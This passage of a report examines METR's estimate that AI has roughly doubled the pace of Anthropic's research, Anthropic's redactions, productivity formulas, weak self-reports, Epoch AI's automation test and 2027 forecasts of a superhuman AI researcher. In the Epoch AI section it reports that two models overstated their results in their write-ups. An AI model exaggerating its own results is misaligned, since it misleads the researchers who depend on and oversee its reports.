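This guess is less certain than the measurement of speed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative, was not the cause. But better data, more staff and ideas that people had without AI could also have contributed, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. METR had access to staff numbers and to Anthropic's records of who was responsible for which advances. Readers can't repeat the attribution because they don't have those records.

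Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. Publication might not have settled the matter, because METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

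METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised their redactions.

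The estimate could be too high because Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, or because the company's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow. It could also be too low, since some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much models' practical effects grew. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in its latest view.

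METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also concluded that the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy.

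### Research automation and merged code

Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI carries out. In August 2026, AI led 26% of the measured work and did none of it fully autonomously. Staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. In OpenAI's internal data, agents complete many research tasks on their own but fail at most of the longer ones.

Code output has grown much faster than AI's share of the research might suggest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each merged eight times as many lines of code into shared projects per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores the quality of the code.

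Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the figure implies. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β was 0.5 and AI helped only with code, eight times as much code would multiply total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

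The formula assumes that code can partly replace other work. One might expect the answer to change a lot if it can't, but the table shows that it hardly does. A higher elasticity means that code is a better substitute for other work:

| Elasticity of substitution | Code written per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
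| 1 (formula above) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will move their time to that work as coding gets faster. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would leave them a great deal of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time on it, so a smaller speed-up would explain the eightfold rise. For a rise of about eightfold, the two effects nearly cancel.

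A bigger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial of AI tools, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become longer by the central estimate of 1.83 times, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and estimates that researchers produce about 1.8 to 2.1 times as much as before. Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful, or coding more because it has become more fun, but AI probably helps with tasks other than coding. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times but says that others at METR disagree.

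More productive researchers do not make progress faster by the same factor, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If compute stays the same, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's preferred figure of 2.5 gives a speed-up of about 1.7 times, the same as METR's guess implies. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the exponents are rough guesses and Kwa's figure is for the spring while METR's is for October.

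### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, those using the company's strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. By Greenblatt's formula, a true 12-fold gain in labour would make research nearly four times as fast, above the top of METR's range. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for the company.

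Researchers had already doubted an earlier, smaller figure, the median fourfold productivity gain reported in Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this figure is very unlikely to be literally true. It would mean that Anthropic gains as much from its AI as it would if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, without any AI. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) likewise argued that the company's survey on model use provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and its framing.

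The best-known reason for caution is METR's randomised trial from the first half of 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces its abstract. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

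The developers in this trial believed they were working 1.25 times as fast when they were working 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. The same correction would lower a 12-fold gain reported in Anthropic's polls only to eightfold, still far more than the overall pace of progress suggests. Most of the gap must therefore have another cause. For example, people may be thinking of the tasks on which AI helps most, or of tasks they would never have done without it.

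The result is also out of date as a measure of what AI can do. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) reports how much AI changed the time taken in a later trial:

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the results alone do not prove that AI had begun to help. METR still thinks it probably had, because the trial missed some of the developers and tasks that AI helped most. Developers who depend on AI have little reason to join a study that forbids it on half of the tasks. This kind of trial is researchers' most reliable method, but it understates the benefit more as the tools improve, because the remaining volunteers become less typical.

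In May 2026, METR (2026) reported a survey in which technical workers estimated, at the median, that AI had made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gain in value can be much smaller than the gain in speed because people use faster tools partly for less important tasks. METR's own employees, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

### Tests of models working alone

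Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) directly tested whether AI can do AI research by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

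*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the failures fit other evidence that models are better at carrying out research than at judging what is worth doing or whether it has worked.

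One reading of these tests is that AI has greatly reduced the effort that routine research takes but left the difficult part to people. The gains would then shrink as researchers run out of routine work to hand over. Models that exaggerate their results could even add work, since someone has to check those results. On this reading, METR's doubling is a large but limited benefit from better tools.

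The other reading is that the tests set a high standard and used models that were already behind. Epoch AI measured the models against a method people had chosen because it worked. Many researchers given the same time and budget would also fail to match it, and companies need only an occasional success from thousands of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 came out in the summer, before Anthropic had finished training the strongest model in METR's study. An agent that can't invent a method may still test ten of a researcher's ideas overnight.

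The tests therefore don't contradict METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing with people in charge. They are stronger evidence against the claim that AI could have replaced those people by October 2026. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life", early hints that such contributions could come soon.

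### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects this to change within about a year. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It defines such a researcher, roughly, as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

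METR's study was the largest single influence on the new forecast. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the team who expected the fastest progress, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then use several methods to estimate when the new researcher will arrive:

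| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation figures | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

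Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments to pursue. Most of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which makes them conservative in that respect. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's similar extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

The methods share much of their evidence, so the agreement between these dates is weaker support than it appears. Two of the methods use employees' estimates of their own productivity in at least one version, and several depend on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. In addition, even the most aggressive version of the full model had given less than a 4% chance to a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. The team kept the few simulated futures that matched, but a model that gave the present such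 a low probability may also be wrong about what follows. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

The forecast also depends on how quickly AI's contribution has been growing. In one version of the full model, the team assumes that AI was making progress only 1.2 times as fast in May 2026. This gives a later forecast than using the November figure alone, because most of the simulated futures that reach 1.7 by November start below 1.2 in May and so grow faster. Kwa's calculation gives a speed-up of about 1.7 in the spring. If that is right, AI's contribution has barely grown since, and the forecast has much less of a trend to extend. Measuring the speed-up the same way on two dates would help more than another method of extrapolating from one date.

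### Narayanan's objection

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues that automating tasks does not produce a discontinuity. The history of programming shows how this can be true. Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand. Compilers, which translate a more readable language into those instructions, took over nearly all of that work, and programmers turned to larger and more ambitious projects. Their job had changed into a different one, though an early programmer might have described it as almost fully automated.

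Narayanan and the AI Futures Project could both accept every measurement in METR's study. They part on whether AI can take over all the work that research requires, or whether automation keeps exposing new work that only people can do. Suppose first that research is a fixed list of tasks, of which AI does a share s instantly. The tasks left to people then limit research to 1/(1 − s) times its usual speed:

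| Share of research done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from human labour |

On this premise, steady automation has modest effects for a long time before they become enormous at the end. A speed-up of 1.7 would fit the early part of such a curve, and forecasters would be right to ask when the list runs out. Even if research no longer needed people, progress would keep accelerating only if the returns to research, r, were above 1.

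Suppose that each time AI takes over half the work, faster research requires new kinds of human judgement, which soon fill the time people had saved. Each round of automation then doubles the speed of research. If the rounds come at regular intervals, research speed grows exponentially and people never run out of work to do. This growth could be very fast, but it would have no discontinuity.

Research taste is therefore the deciding issue. Lifland's team assumes that AI's research taste will improve along with its other abilities and surpass that of the best human researchers. If so, AI could also do the new work that automation creates, and the comparison with compilers fails, because a compiler can't choose its next project. Epoch AI's test and the study by Kirgis and colleagues come closest to direct evidence, and the models in them fell well short. But they measured AI's research taste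 only as it stood in 2026, and the forecast depends on how fast it is improving. Repeating Epoch AI's test with each new generation of models, on methods too recent for them to know, would show whether the 15% is rising towards the level of human researchers.
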